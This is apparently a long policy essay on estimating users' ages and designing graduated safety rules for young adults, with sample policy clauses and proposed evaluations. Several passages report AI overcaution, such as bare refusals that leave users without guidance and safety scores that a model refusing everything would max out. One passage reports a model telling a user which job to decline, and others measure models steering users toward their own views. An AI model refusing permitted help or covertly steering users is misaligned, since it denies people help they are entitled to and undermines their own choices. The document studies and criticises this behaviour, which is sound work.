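Student life is a tempting but unreliable clue that a user is young. Seventeen-year-olds and forty-five-year-olds can both attend college, while many nineteen-year-olds work full time. Zhang and colleagues also note that a message about school may concern the user's child or the user's own past. Their system mistook more adults for minors when they removed the part that supplied similar cases and other context.

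Even events that seem specific to young adulthood can be misleading evidence of a user's age. Zaman and Garimella's instructions to their model included an example in which someone asks about registering to vote for the first time and getting a first driver's license, and the model should conclude that the person is eighteen to twenty-four. But an immigrant who has just become a citizen at forty might ask the same things.

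Writing style can be just as misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six language models could match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were seventeen, twenty-eight and forty-five. The seventeen-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the forty-five-year-old had joked about hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 matched 94 percent of the answers correctly, but three models did about as well as guessing or worse. One of them, DeepSeek V4, attributed the seventeen-year-old's answer to an adult in 90 percent of its attempts.

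When the models had to estimate the seventeen-year-old's age without a list of options, the best one came within three years only a third of the time. The results show how a model can misjudge the age of a teenager who writes carefully or a middle-aged person who writes casually. Lee used only three texts, which happened to run against the usual stereotypes, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes in general.

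A developer could not reliably avoid these errors by acting only when the model is confident. In Lee's tests, three of the six models were on average more confident when they were wrong, and two others' confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Context could also reduce accuracy. Claude Fable 5's fell from 94 to 69 percent when Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology exam.

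Disability could cause similar errors when age is estimated from text. An adult with an intellectual disability who writes in short, simple sentences might seem much younger than they are. None of these experiments tested for this, but a developer should before using writing style to decide what adults can see.

### Users who hide their age

Classifiers may also become less accurate once people know which signals they use. Roussel (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?*, argues that young users quickly learn to imitate adult language, and that a minor on a shared device can be mistaken for an adult who used the account earlier. Roussel offers no data, but both problems seem likely. A nineteen-year-old who wants a fasting plan could mention a mortgage and two children, and the assistant would have little reason to doubt it.

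The users most likely to disguise their age are those who most want the restricted answers, and they may include some of the people the restriction is meant to protect. A classifier could therefore perform well in tests on old conversations and then miss many of the important cases after launch.

Users who hide their age can also get worse answers. If a nineteen-year-old thinks mentioning university will lead to a refusal, they may leave out that they live alone, have exams that week and have hardly eaten since Monday. Those details would help an assistant recognize danger to a user of any age.

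### The privacy cost of accuracy

Developers will usually have to analyze more of what people write to estimate age more accurately from conversations. Zaman and Garimella classed 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. Users rarely stated their age, so a model that relies on conversation has to infer it from other details about their lives.

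The same histories can also reveal other traits. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.3 scored 0.51 for predicting age bracket, 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country. In a smaller group of 212 Indian users, the researchers also used ChatGPT histories to predict religion, income, education and voting preference, with varying success. A developer that analyzes everyone's conversations to find the nineteen-year-olds could infer these other traits in much the same way.

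A developer could also use an age estimate to target advertising. Advertisers would probably pay to reach young adults who are choosing a first bank account or credit card, and OpenAI shows advertisements to some adults. A developer that estimates age to protect users could promise not to use the estimate for advertising, but users would find it hard to check whether it kept the promise.

Identity documents would be more accurate and require less analysis of conversations, but even a forty-year-old would have to prove that she was over twenty-five to avoid a rule for young adults. TechRadar quoted one user who threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

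OpenAI says Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days. This limits how much a thief could steal at once but doesn't remove the risk. TechRadar wrote that Persona passes on only a yes or no, but OpenAI now says on its help page that it receives a birth date or an age estimate. For a tier ending at twenty-five, OpenAI would need to know only whether the user was over twenty-five, so Persona could withhold the exact birth date.

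Developers can also reduce the drawbacks of age estimation by doing it less often. Zhang and colleagues use a separate step to decide whether a request justifies estimating age, and a mention of school isn't enough. They warn against using the estimate on its own to trigger serious automated action, and recommend human review and appeals in uncertain cases. Applying the same idea to young adults, a developer might estimate age when someone asks for a five-day fasting plan, but would have no reason to when someone wants help with a spreadsheet.

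## What would a graduated rule tell the assistant to do?

A developer that knew every user's exact age would still have to decide how the assistant should use it. Under a graduated approach, protection changes in steps instead of ending all at once at eighteen. The developer needs a list of possible responses and a way to choose among them, and has to decide what may affect that choice, such as the user's age, something in the conversation or a setting the user has chosen.

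### Seven possible responses

An assistant has several options between writing the five-day fasting plan and refusing to discuss it. An intervention ladder orders such options by how much they limit the user:

| Step | Response to the fasting request |
|---|---|
| Full help | Write the plan as asked |
| Added facts | Write the plan and explain who should never fast and which symptoms mean stopping |
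| A question about circumstances | Ask about medical conditions and past eating disorders before writing anything |
| A warning | State plainly that the fast could cause serious harm, then help if the user still wants the plan |
| A suggested delay or human contact | Suggest waiting until morning or talking to a doctor first |
| Partial help | Explain the risks and offer a gentler diet, but openly leave out the schedule |
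| Refusal | Decline to help with the fast |

The idea of a graduated rule comes from public health. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* proposed a ladder for judging government policies, with eight rungs that run from doing nothing to eliminating people's choice. Policies on higher rungs need stronger justification.

*Snakes and Ladders* (Dawson, 2016) objects that the council's rungs have no clear order. Building a cycle lane ranks as more intrusive than handing out information about cycling, although a cycle lane restricts nobody. The assistant's ladder has the same problem. Some users will mind a question about eating disorders more than a warning, because answering the question reveals sensitive information. Dawson also points out that doing nothing differs from monitoring. Similarly, a user who gets full help has less privacy if software scans the conversation for signs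 of distress.

The lowest rung isn't always the best for autonomy either. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticizes the council for assuming that people have most autonomy when nobody intervenes, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which interventions can increase autonomy as well as reduce it. For example, telling a user which symptoms are dangerous gives them more control over a fast than giving them only a schedule.

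Even at the strictest level of a graduated rule, a refusal can leave people without help. An, Zhang and colleagues argue in *CR4T* (2026) that refusals often leave adolescents without guidance, and they propose a system that rewrites both unsafe answers and bare refusals as guidance. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested questions that children might ask and found that 83.8 percent of responses about self-harm refused without giving adequate guidance. Bare refusals serve adults who need help no better.

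*SaplingGuard* (2026) describes a system for adolescents that rewords a risky request before the model answers it, keeping the legitimate part. If a developer did this to a twenty-year-old's request without telling them, the user would get an answer to a question they hadn't asked. When the assistant gives only partial help, it should therefore include a sentence saying what it left out.

The assistant should also take care when asking users questions. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse a possibly illicit request. Someone with bad intentions can lie. A user planning a fast has more reason to be honest about their health, but only if honesty gets them better help. If admitting to a past eating disorder led to a refusal, users would soon learn to deny it. So the user's answer should mainly change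 what advice the assistant gives.

The law often requires adults to wait before acting on a decision. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) lists compulsory waiting periods for marriage, divorce, sterilization and, in some American states, buying a gun. These laws give people time to change their minds. An assistant that suggests a delay is less restrictive, because the user can ignore it.

### When is a step worth taking?

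A developer can use a simple decision rule. A step is worth taking if

*p* × *H* × *e* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of serious harm, *H* is its size, *e* is the share of it that the step prevents, and *c* is the burden the step places on the user. This is close to the earlier test for asymmetric paternalism, except that *c* is an average over all users. The burden includes lost time and help, and any insult or lost practice in making decisions.

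Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious harm from a fast is as bad as losing 1,000 hours, and that the chance of it is 0.002 for older users and 0.003 for young adults. A step that reduces this chance by 30 percent then has an expected benefit equal to saving 36 minutes for an older user and 54 minutes for a young adult. Both should get the step if its burden is equal to losing less than 36 minutes, and neither should if it is equal to losing more than 54. Age decides the matter only when the burden is between the two.

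Suppose the user mentions something that multiplies the chance of harm by twenty, such as a recent eating disorder. The expected benefit of the step rises to 12 for the older user and 18 for the young adult. The expected benefit for a forty-year-old who mentions such a risk is about thirteen times that for a twenty-year-old who doesn't.

Several steps may pass the test at once, so the developer should choose the one with the largest benefit after subtracting its cost. The table below does this for three steps, again with invented values for *e* and *c*:

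| Step | *e* | *c* | Older, no cue | Young adult, no cue | Older, with cue | Young adult, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added facts | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.20 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
| Suggested delay | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.05 | **0.25** | **11.35** | **17.35** |
| Refusal | 0.35 | 5.00 | −4.30 | −3.95 | 9.00 | 16.00 |

Without a cue, the assistant should give the older user added facts and suggest a delay to the young adult, though for the young adult the delay is only slightly better than added facts. With a cue, it should suggest the delay to both. Refusal also passes the test when there is a cue, but it averts only a little more harm than the delay and burdens the user much more. In practice, *e* could even be negative for a refusal if it sent users to a worse source.

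Multiplying both risks by twenty probably exaggerates how much age still matters once the assistant has seen a cue. Suppose the fast seriously harms 5 percent of people with a hidden eating disorder and 0.1 percent of everyone else. If 2 percent of older users and 4 percent of young adults have one, the average risks are about 0.002 and 0.003, as before. But everyone with the disorder faces the same 5 percent risk, so once the assistant knows a user has it, the user's age doesn't change the estimate.

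Nobody knows the true values well enough for an assistant to calculate them during a conversation. Developers could use the formula when they write default behaviors, mainly to find out which assumptions change the answer. OpenAI gives its models lists of considerations for gray areas and doesn't claim that one mechanical rule could settle them. A soft paternalist would first ask whether the choice is voluntary enough to be left alone, a condition the formula leaves out.

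### Five ways to decide who gets more protection

To compare the designs on equal terms, suppose they use the same ladder and decision rule and differ only in what may move a user up the ladder.

**One standard for all adults.** The developer sets one default for each kind of request, for adults of every age. The developer then needs no age data beyond what keeps minors out, and the assistant can't insult a twenty-year-old by giving older adults better answers. A single standard can also account for inexperience. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw, and the assistant assumes they are a beginner because the subject hasn't come up before. Beginners of any age then get the safety advice, and experts spend a few seconds hearing advice they don't need.

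The main failure is that one answer can't suit everyone. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers to health and money questions from three leading models. Another model rated the answers' safety on a seven-point scale, with and without a description of the person asking. Without a description, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for people with several serious vulnerabilities, such as debt combined with illness and isolation, and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable people. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against human experts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

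**Protection triggered by risk cues at any age.** Here the assistant gives more protection when the conversation suggests danger. It can protect a forty-year-old in crisis without being more cautious with a healthy twenty-year-old. One reason to prefer this design, according to the appendix to *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), is that risk depends on how a person's characteristics interact with their situation. Cues can also be indirect. In another of OpenAI's examples, an ordinary shopping question becomes a sign of possible suicidal thoughts because the user has just mentioned losing a job and being unable to pay rent.

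The assistant has to notice the cue and respond well to it, which current models do imperfectly. When Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the user to each question, the score for the most vulnerable people rose only from 3 to almost 4. Poorly chosen facts probably don't explain the small improvement. For health questions, the five facts that users thought they would be most likely to share overlapped almost completely with the five that professionals considered most relevant.

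Personal context from earlier conversations can also lead a model to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one, according to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026). For example, after months of talk about marathon training, a model might treat an extreme fast as part of the training. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *YouthSafe*, found that widely used moderation models often missed risks in young people's conversations with AI. A developer could train its moderation models on more conversations with young adults and still apply the same rule at every age.

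**An age tier for young adults in named subjects** can protect people who give no cues, including someone in the first weeks of an eating disorder who doesn't yet see it as one. It is also easier for a model to follow. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* compared versions of the same questions with no sign that a child was asking, with hints, and with an instruction stating that the user was aged seven to eleven. Hints improved every model's answers, but unevenly, and the explicit instruction worked more reliably. If the same is true of adults, a model told that a user is twenty would adapt more consistently than one that has to infer age from hints.

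If the tier covers only named subjects, the developer has to justify each one. There is reasonable evidence for including extreme dieting and gambling, but not drug overdose. Even a well-chosen tier may achieve little. Under the invented numbers, if 300 of every 1,000 users are young adults and none show a cue, suggesting a delay to the young adults instead of adding facts produces a total gain of 15 units. Doing the same for another ten users who do show a cue, with the same mix of ages, produces a gain of 86.5 units.

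The gain of 15 also assumes that the developer knows everyone's age. The classifier from the earlier example finds 240 of the young adults but also flags 140 older users. With that classifier, the tier does more harm than good, because the young adults gain 12 and the older users lose 21. A small change in the harm from the delay, from 0.65 to 0.62, would put the tier slightly ahead. An age tier therefore suits steps that burden users so little that misjudging someone's age hardly matters, although most of those steps are worth offering to everybody.

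A graduated rule could phase out the protections in ChatGPT for Teens between eighteen and twenty-one for users who had teen accounts. Those protections include break reminders, homework reminders and a warning that OpenAI added for users about to upload a sensitive picture. At eighteen, the parent's control would end, as it does now, but the user would take over the quiet hours and study hours instead of losing them. Homework reminders could stop at nineteen. Break reminders and the "Reduce sensitive content" setting could stay on until twenty-one, unless the user switched them off sooner.

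A taper doesn't require the company to guess again who is twenty, because the account already has a birthday attached to it. It also makes the change at eighteen less abrupt without taking away anything the user had. Its main flaw is that it covers only people who used the teenage version. It misses anyone who opens an account at nineteen, and anyone who claimed at fourteen to be eighteen, who may have needed protection most. At a company without a teenage version, such as Anthropic, it would cover no one.

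**Safeguards users choose for themselves** involve hardly any paternalism, so they can go further than the others. A user could ask the assistant never to discuss calorie restriction with them, or to stop all conversation at midnight. They could also ask it to wait a day before accepting any request to remove these limits. The wait would hold them to a decision they made when they were calm, so they couldn't remove a limit at the moment it was meant to help.

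Many of the people who most need optional safeguards won't set them up, as with ChatGPT's existing ones. A developer could reduce this problem by asking every adult which safeguards they want when they open an account, and again when a teenage account becomes an adult one. OpenAI already introduces teenagers to their safety features when they start. A version for adults could show the choices on one screen, with none selected in advance, and let the user decline them all.

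A developer can combine these designs. Most combinations would start with one standard and add cues, because ignoring obvious danger would be hard to defend whatever the user's age. It is harder to decide whether age should change anything beyond that.

### The same five requests at twenty and at forty

The table below starts with the response that one standard would give at both ages and shows what the other designs would add:

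| Request | One standard | Risk cue that calls for more | Age tier at twenty | Taper or chosen safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing recreational drugs | Facts about dangers and emergencies, but no instructions | The user has already taken something or feels unwell | Little reason for one | An alert to a chosen contact |
| Leaving university | Full help, with facts about alternatives | Despair, or a sudden decision after sleepless nights | No reason for one | Little |
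| Trading with borrowed money | Facts, a question and a warning | Borrowing to win back losses | Perhaps a firmer warning | A waiting period the user sets |
| Extreme fasting | Facts and a warning | Self-disgust or a wish to hide the fast | A question about eating disorders first | The sensitive-content setting stays on |
| Nightly emotional reliance | Warmth, and encouragement to see other people | Giving up friends or sleep | Little evidence for one | Break reminders and quiet hours |

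The taper can affect only the twenty-year-old, because nobody who is forty today ever had a teenage ChatGPT account.

#### Mixing recreational drugs

A mistake can be fatal, so the assistant shouldn't help plan the drug mixture at either age. It should still explain that drugs that seem tolerable alone can be dangerous together, describe what an emergency looks like, and say that calling for help early saves lives. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out instructions for illicit activities but allowed neutral information about their consequences, and promised people easy access to safety-critical information.

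The twenty-year-old may know less than the forty-year-old, but the assistant can assume that either is inexperienced, as it did with the chainsaw. Cues from the user should change the answer most. If either user has already taken something and feels ill, the assistant should direct them to emergency help before discussing anything else. If a user's questions over months show that they are using more drugs, or using them alone, the assistant should suggest talking to a doctor, even if no single message would justify it.

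#### Leaving university

This choice shapes a person's life, but people can usually recover from getting it wrong. The assistant should help, and mention things the user may not have considered, such as the option of a leave of absence or what happens to fees already paid. OpenAI's example of a user wondering whether to end a relationship shows a suitable tone. In it, the assistant helps the user think about what has changed and leaves the decision to them.

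The assistant has no good reason to be more cautious with a twenty-year-old student than with a forty-year-old, who may have given up a job and borrowed money to enroll, and so have more to lose. But if either wants to withdraw tonight after several nights without sleep, the assistant should suggest waiting. In a similar case, OpenAI wanted the assistant to suggest rest to someone who hadn't slept for two nights and felt close to universal truths, instead of finding them flights for the next day. Waiting usually does little harm, but it could cost the student a refund if the deadline is midnight, so the assistant should ask about that first.

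#### Trading with borrowed money

At both ages, the assistant should explain that the user will still owe the money if the investment fails, and ask how much they could afford to lose. When a user asks whether to buy a particular company's stock, OpenAI wants the assistant to mention that broad index funds serve most people better and to give arguments for and against the purchase, rather than just say it can't give financial advice.

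Young adults have more gambling problems, and borrowing to trade can resemble gambling. But the twenty-year-old has more years to recover, while the forty-year-old may be risking a family's home. Suppose the twenty-year-old has a 3 percent chance of a serious loss that does 400 units of harm, and the forty-year-old has a 2 percent chance of one that does 600. The expected harm is 12 units for both. A developer that looked only at the chance of loss would protect the wrong user about half the time. Borrowing to recover earlier losses is a much clearer sign of trouble, and the assistant should respond to it with a warning and a suggestion to stop for the day.

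#### Extreme fasting

An age tier is easier to justify for this request than for the other four, because eating disorders so often begin in young adulthood. Under a tier, the assistant could ask the twenty-year-old about eating disorders before answering, but give the forty-year-old the facts and the warning straight away. The difference would be small enough to accept when the developer gets someone's age wrong. But the question takes only a few seconds, so the developer would have to explain why the assistant shouldn't ask the forty-year-old too.

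If the danger is great enough, a developer might also leave out the schedule for users of every age. Some messages should get the same careful answer whoever sends them. OpenAI's example is a user who expresses hatred of their body and wants to starve without other people noticing. Without needing to know the user's age, the assistant acknowledges the distress, says that starvation and secrecy aren't a healthy solution, and offers to look for another way.

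#### Nightly emotional reliance

A user who talks to an assistant every night about feeling lonely never makes a single request that the assistant could sensibly refuse. Each message may be harmless, and the possible harm comes from the pattern. Refusing would also take support away from someone who may have no one else. OpenAI tells its assistant never to change the subject or quit in conversations about mental health.

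OpenAI also forbids the assistant to form any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human company, a rule that applied to adults before the stricter rules for teenagers existed. If a user of either age talks about dropping their friends because the assistant understands them better, the assistant should gently argue for keeping the friends. Beyond that, the most suitable protection is one the user chooses in the daytime, such as quiet hours after midnight. A twenty-year-old on the taper would still get break reminders, and a forty-year-old could switch them on.

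### What the clauses might look like

The clauses below illustrate how a developer could write a narrow age tier for fasting alongside a common standard for everything else. They are not any developer's policy.

Under a graduated rule, the assistant asks one question about medical conditions and eating disorders before writing an extended fasting plan for a user aged eighteen to twenty-five. In all other subjects it uses the same defaults for every adult, and it responds to risk cues in the same way at every age. It uses the age an adult states, without asking for proof or setting that age aside because of the user's writing style, job or interests. If an adult's age is unknown, it uses the ordinary adult defaults and does not try to work out whether the user is under twenty-six. If the user may be under eighteen, it follows the rules for minors. When age changes an answer, including by shortening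 it, the assistant says so in one sentence, gives the reason and explains how to switch the difference off. An adult may switch off the age-based question at any time, without giving a reason or a document. A user who disputes the age on their account may ask a person to review it, and that person must reply within seven days. The question stops on the user's twenty-sixth birthday, and the clause requiring it lapses twelve months after publication unless the developer publishes evidence for keeping it.

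The scope clause lets the assistant use age only as a reason to ask a question. A developer that adopted the clause would have to reconcile it with the rest of its model specification. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI accepted that some rules may vary with a user's age, but its fairness rule told the assistant not to discriminate by demographic details when helping people make decisions, unless the law or the context requires it. The developer should therefore state its evidence about eating disorders next to the clause, so that readers can judge whether the exception is justified.

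Under the clauses, an assistant that is unsure of a user's age does not apply the young-adult tier. This reverses the cautious default that OpenAI uses at eighteen. A wrong guess at eighteen can expose a child to adult material, while a wrong guess at twenty-five means only that the assistant fails to ask a young adult one question. Applying the tier to everyone of unknown age would also put most adults in a tier designed for younger users. Users could lie about their age to avoid the question, but they have little reason to because they can switch it off.

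The disclosure clause follows from a principle OpenAI already had, that its assistant must not quietly apply an instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the instruction is explicitly confidential. The wording of the disclosure affects how the user takes it. A twenty-year-old may feel insulted to hear that her brain is unfinished, which is a poor reason for extra protection anyway. She may not mind hearing that the assistant asks about eating disorders because they often begin at her age.

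OpenAI usually illustrates its rules with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to a difficult request. For these clauses, the example could be a twenty-year-old who asks for the five-day plan and mentions no health problems. An acceptable answer would ask the question, explain in a sentence why age prompted it, and say how to turn it off. An unacceptable answer would give a vague plan that omits the important parts and let the user think it was complete. A second unacceptable answer could refuse outright because the user is under twenty-six.

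If users can switch the question off, some people with eating disorders will do so. That is a weakness, but the switch removes only the question that age triggers. If the same user later describes fainting or hiding meals from their family, the scope clause still requires the assistant to respond, as it would for a forty-year-old.

The expiry clause has two dates because the rule can become wrong as the user gets older or as the models change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision of the Model Spec removed outdated guidance written for earlier models that didn't reason before answering. An age-based question could become outdated in the same way if later models got much better at noticing an eating disorder from the conversation itself.

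## How could anyone check that the rule works and is fair?

To keep the age-based question beyond its first twelve months, the developer would have to show that the assistant follows the rule and that the question does some good. Under the rule, the assistant asks twenty-year-olds one extra question about fasting and otherwise treats them like any other adult. Outsiders can check this by comparing the answers it gives twenty-year-olds and older adults, but finding out whether the question helps requires studying users.

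### Tests that compare minors with adults

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. One AI model played the user for up to six turns, and another judged whether the assistant had shown a particular behavior, such as encouraging the user to think for themselves. Each scenario had one version with a teenager aged thirteen to seventeen and one with an adult. The assistants avoided harmful behavior 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers, but were 26.7 points less likely to offer them small steps to try on their own.

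The second figure is much less certain than it looks. Each behavior had thirty conversations per age group (three scenarios with each of ten models), so 26.7 points is a difference of eight conversations. With 809 behaviors to compare, chance alone will produce some large gaps. The two versions could also differ in more than age, for example by placing one learner in secondary school and the other in adult education. Because all adults formed one group, the results can't show whether assistants treat nineteen-year-olds differently from forty-year-olds.

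*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* examines more closely how models react to signs of age, though only for children. Across thirteen models and 500 questions, hints that the user was a child raised the average score by 0.89 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and an explicit instruction raised it by 1.67. Hints also raised the share of answers with factual errors from 3.4 to 7.6 percent, so a model may become less accurate when it adapts its answers for a young user.

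Some of the hints about age also changed the question. In one pair, the user asks whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy, and the hinted version adds that the user has just praised a school friend's funny-looking drawing. The drawing might change a model's answer even if the hint about age has no effect.

Common Sense Media's researchers tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts in all. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, they tried prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated them after OpenAI launched the teenage version on August 18. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that where clinicians thought an answer should include a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline 33 percent of the time before the launch and 23 percent afterward. Referrals to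 a medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, although ChatGPT more often suggested talking to a trusted adult.

A change of model, rather than the teenage version, may have caused these declines. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company began replacing the model behind everyday chats on August 6, after most of the first round of testing and before the second. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of the new model's replies followed the company's policies, down from 96.7 percent for the previous model. Common Sense Media could have separated the two explanations by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds. If referrals had fallen just as much on adult accounts, the new model would be the likelier cause.

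OpenAI now publishes scores for how well its models follow the rules for teenage users. On difficult examples about eating disorders, the score rose from 63.5 percent for the previous model to 80.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences. With about fifty independent examples per model, a rise that large would be significant on a simple test, so either the set of examples is small or OpenAI used a stricter test.

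The scores also seem to measure only whether the model gives teenagers something it shouldn't, so a model that refused everything could score 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model refuses fewer legitimate requests, but that result is separate from the evaluations for teenagers.

### How models answer a twenty-one-year-old

No published test appears to isolate users aged eighteen to twenty-five. *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for voice assistants, includes an age test that covers only children, middle-aged people and the elderly. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) treats people aged eighteen to twenty-four as a separate group, but it examines persuasive messages about climate change that models wrote for them. A model could tailor such messages to young adults and still give them the same advice as everyone else.

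The nearest test of advice is by Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, who put four questions about quitting smoking to six models. The questions came from twelve invented users aged sixteen, twenty-one, forty or sixty-eight, with different levels of medical knowledge. The researchers repeated each question five times, with and without an extra instruction to the model, and collected 2,880 answers. Without the instruction, the models named prescription medications for quitting at these rates:

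| Model | Age 16 | Age 21 | Age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 57% | 70% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet | 50% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 78% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 37% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 83% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 100% | 98% |

On average, the rate was 41 percent at sixteen, 78 percent at twenty-one and 86 percent at forty. Most of the change came before twenty-one, and three of the models treated twenty-one and forty almost alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest exception. Doctors have some reason to be more cautious about these medications with a sixteen-year-old, but the American guidance is the same at twenty-one as at forty.

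Even so, age may not explain the gap between the two adult groups. One of the twenty-one-year-olds had started smoking at parties, while one of the forty-year-olds had smoked a pack a day for fifteen years. A model might reasonably mention medication sooner to the heavier smoker. Each percentage also comes from sixty answers to only twelve prompts. Yousefi and colleagues therefore present their results as differences between scenarios and don't attribute them to age alone.

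The extra instruction set a "factual floor", a list of core medical facts that the model should give every user when they are relevant. The model could still adapt its tone and vocabulary. With this instruction, the average rates at twenty-one and forty were within one percentage point of each other. But on the questions that didn't involve pregnancy, Grok's answers covered 5.5 of seven kinds of fact, down from 6.1. A developer can make answers more equal by telling everyone less, so a fairness test has to measure how good the answers are as well as how much they differ.

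### A test for young adults

In a paired-prompt test, researchers send a model the same request repeatedly, changing only the user's apparent age, and compare the answers. To test the rule about fasting, they could write about 650 requests on drugs, leaving university, trading, fasting and loneliness, along with some harmless ones, such as help with a spreadsheet. They would send each request without an age and then with stated ages of 17, 18, 20, 23, 25, 26, 30 and 40.

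If the assistant follows the rule, its answers about extended fasting should change at eighteen and again at twenty-six. Its answers on other subjects should change only at eighteen, where the rules for minors end. If it is slightly more cautious with twenty-year-olds than with twenty-three-year-olds, and with twenty-three-year-olds than with thirty-year-olds, it is probably acting on a general idea of what young people are like, which the rule doesn't allow. Users who give no age should get the same answers as forty-year-olds.

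Some test requests should only hint at the user's age. For example, one version might mention a seminar the next morning and the other a staff meeting. The rule requires the assistant to ignore such hints with adults, so a consistent difference between the answers would be a failure. The two details should be similar in length and seriousness, or the researchers will be measuring the effect of those differences.

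The test should also include speakers of different dialects, because an age gap found in one dialect could disappear or reverse in another. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents working with speakers of Standard American English completed tasks about 3 percentage points more often for people aged fifty-five and over than for those aged eighteen to thirty-four. Among speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agents completed tasks 7.6 points less often for the older group.

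Researchers should also test the finished product, because the model may respond to an age the user mentions while the account settings stay the same. Fowler reports that when testers using adult accounts told ChatGPT they were thirteen, it gave advice for a thirteen-year-old, but OpenAI left the accounts in the adult version. For young adults, researchers could compare accounts that list the user as twenty with accounts where the user only mentions being twenty in a chat.

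Single questions can't show how an assistant responds when a user mentions something worrying later in a conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) describes a way to test this with branching conversations. Clinicians keep the case the same but vary how much a simulated teenager discloses, whether the teenager accepts help, or how the teenager reacts to a refusal. In a version for adults, a user could ask for a fasting plan, chat about recipes for several turns, and then mention fainting the previous day. Researchers would run the conversation with a user aged twenty and a user aged forty, then repeat both without the mention of fainting.

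Comparisons can also be harder when conversations branch. *SAFE-Teen* notes that researchers can compare accepting help with declining it only if the chatbot offers help. If an assistant offers help to the twenty-year-old but not to the forty-year-old, the researchers should record that difference as a finding instead of discarding the conversation.

Anyone checking the rule should score every reply, not just the last one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe a simulated user who was choosing between two jobs. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user compare them, then wrote "Turn down this offer" when pressed, and later said it had been too certain. Someone who read only the final reply would have missed the one in which the model made the decision for the user.

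### Counting both kinds of failure

A test that looks only for dangerous answers rewards an assistant for refusing too much, and a test that looks only for refusals rewards it for ignoring danger. *SaplingGuard*, which describes a safety system for adolescents, acknowledges that stricter moderation can make answers less useful but leaves the balance to future evaluation. For young adults, researchers should measure both from the start:

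| Measure | Too much protection | Too little protection |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Refusing a plan at twenty that the assistant would write at forty | Helping a user of any age plan a dangerous mix of drugs |
| Missing facts | Leaving out how to withdraw from university | Leaving out who should never fast |
| Warnings | Repeating a warning the user has acknowledged | Not mentioning that borrowed money is still owed after a loss |
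| Condescension | Telling an adult to ask their parents first | Treating a confused beginner as an expert |
| Missed danger | Treating ordinary homesickness as a crisis | Continuing with the fasting plan after the user mentions fainting |

Before anyone sees the models' answers, specialists should list the facts that a good answer needs. People should then check at least a sample of the answers, because software that searches for words can misread them. Yousefi and colleagues' program counted an answer as naming a medication even if the answer told a pregnant user not to take it.

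Treating users as experts can also do harm. In the smoking test, Claude Sonnet gave an average of 2.7 of the seven kinds of fact to users who claimed expertise, compared with 4.2 to novices. A twenty-year-old who wants an assistant to take them seriously might exaggerate what they know and so get a less complete answer.

Condescension is harder to score than a missing fact. *TELEVAL* gives its top score to answers whose style strongly suits the user's age group, such as playful language for children. If researchers scored answers to young adults that way, they could reward condescension. OpenAI promises not to condescend to teenagers, so it would be strange to expect less for adults.

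Young adults should rate the tone of the answers without knowing what user age each was written for. Researchers would first have to remove phrases such as "at your age". *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) criticizes technical research on refusals for scoring only accuracy and not how users experience the refusals. Two refusals can withhold the same fasting schedule, but one may leave the user feeling respected while the other may make them unlikely to ask again.

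The researchers should publish the two kinds of failure separately. A single average would let a developer offset one missed emergency by cutting a few dozen unnecessary warnings, and readers couldn't tell.

### Finding influence that the assistant doesn't mention

An assistant can also steer someone without refusing or warning, by making one option sound better than the other. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured this in six models, using 220 questions with no agreed answer. They first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, a user leaned toward one side or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other AI models scored the replies from −4 to +4, depending on which side each supported and how strongly.

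Suppose positive scores favor the model's own side. Let *a* be the score when the user agrees with the model and *b* the score when the user disagrees. The researchers calculate two kinds of influence:

model's influence = (*a* + *b*) / 2

user's influence = (*a* − *b*) / 2

If the model backs whatever the user says, the scores are +4 and −4, so the model's influence is 0 and the user's is 4. If it pushes its own view regardless of what the user says, both scores are +4, so the model's influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

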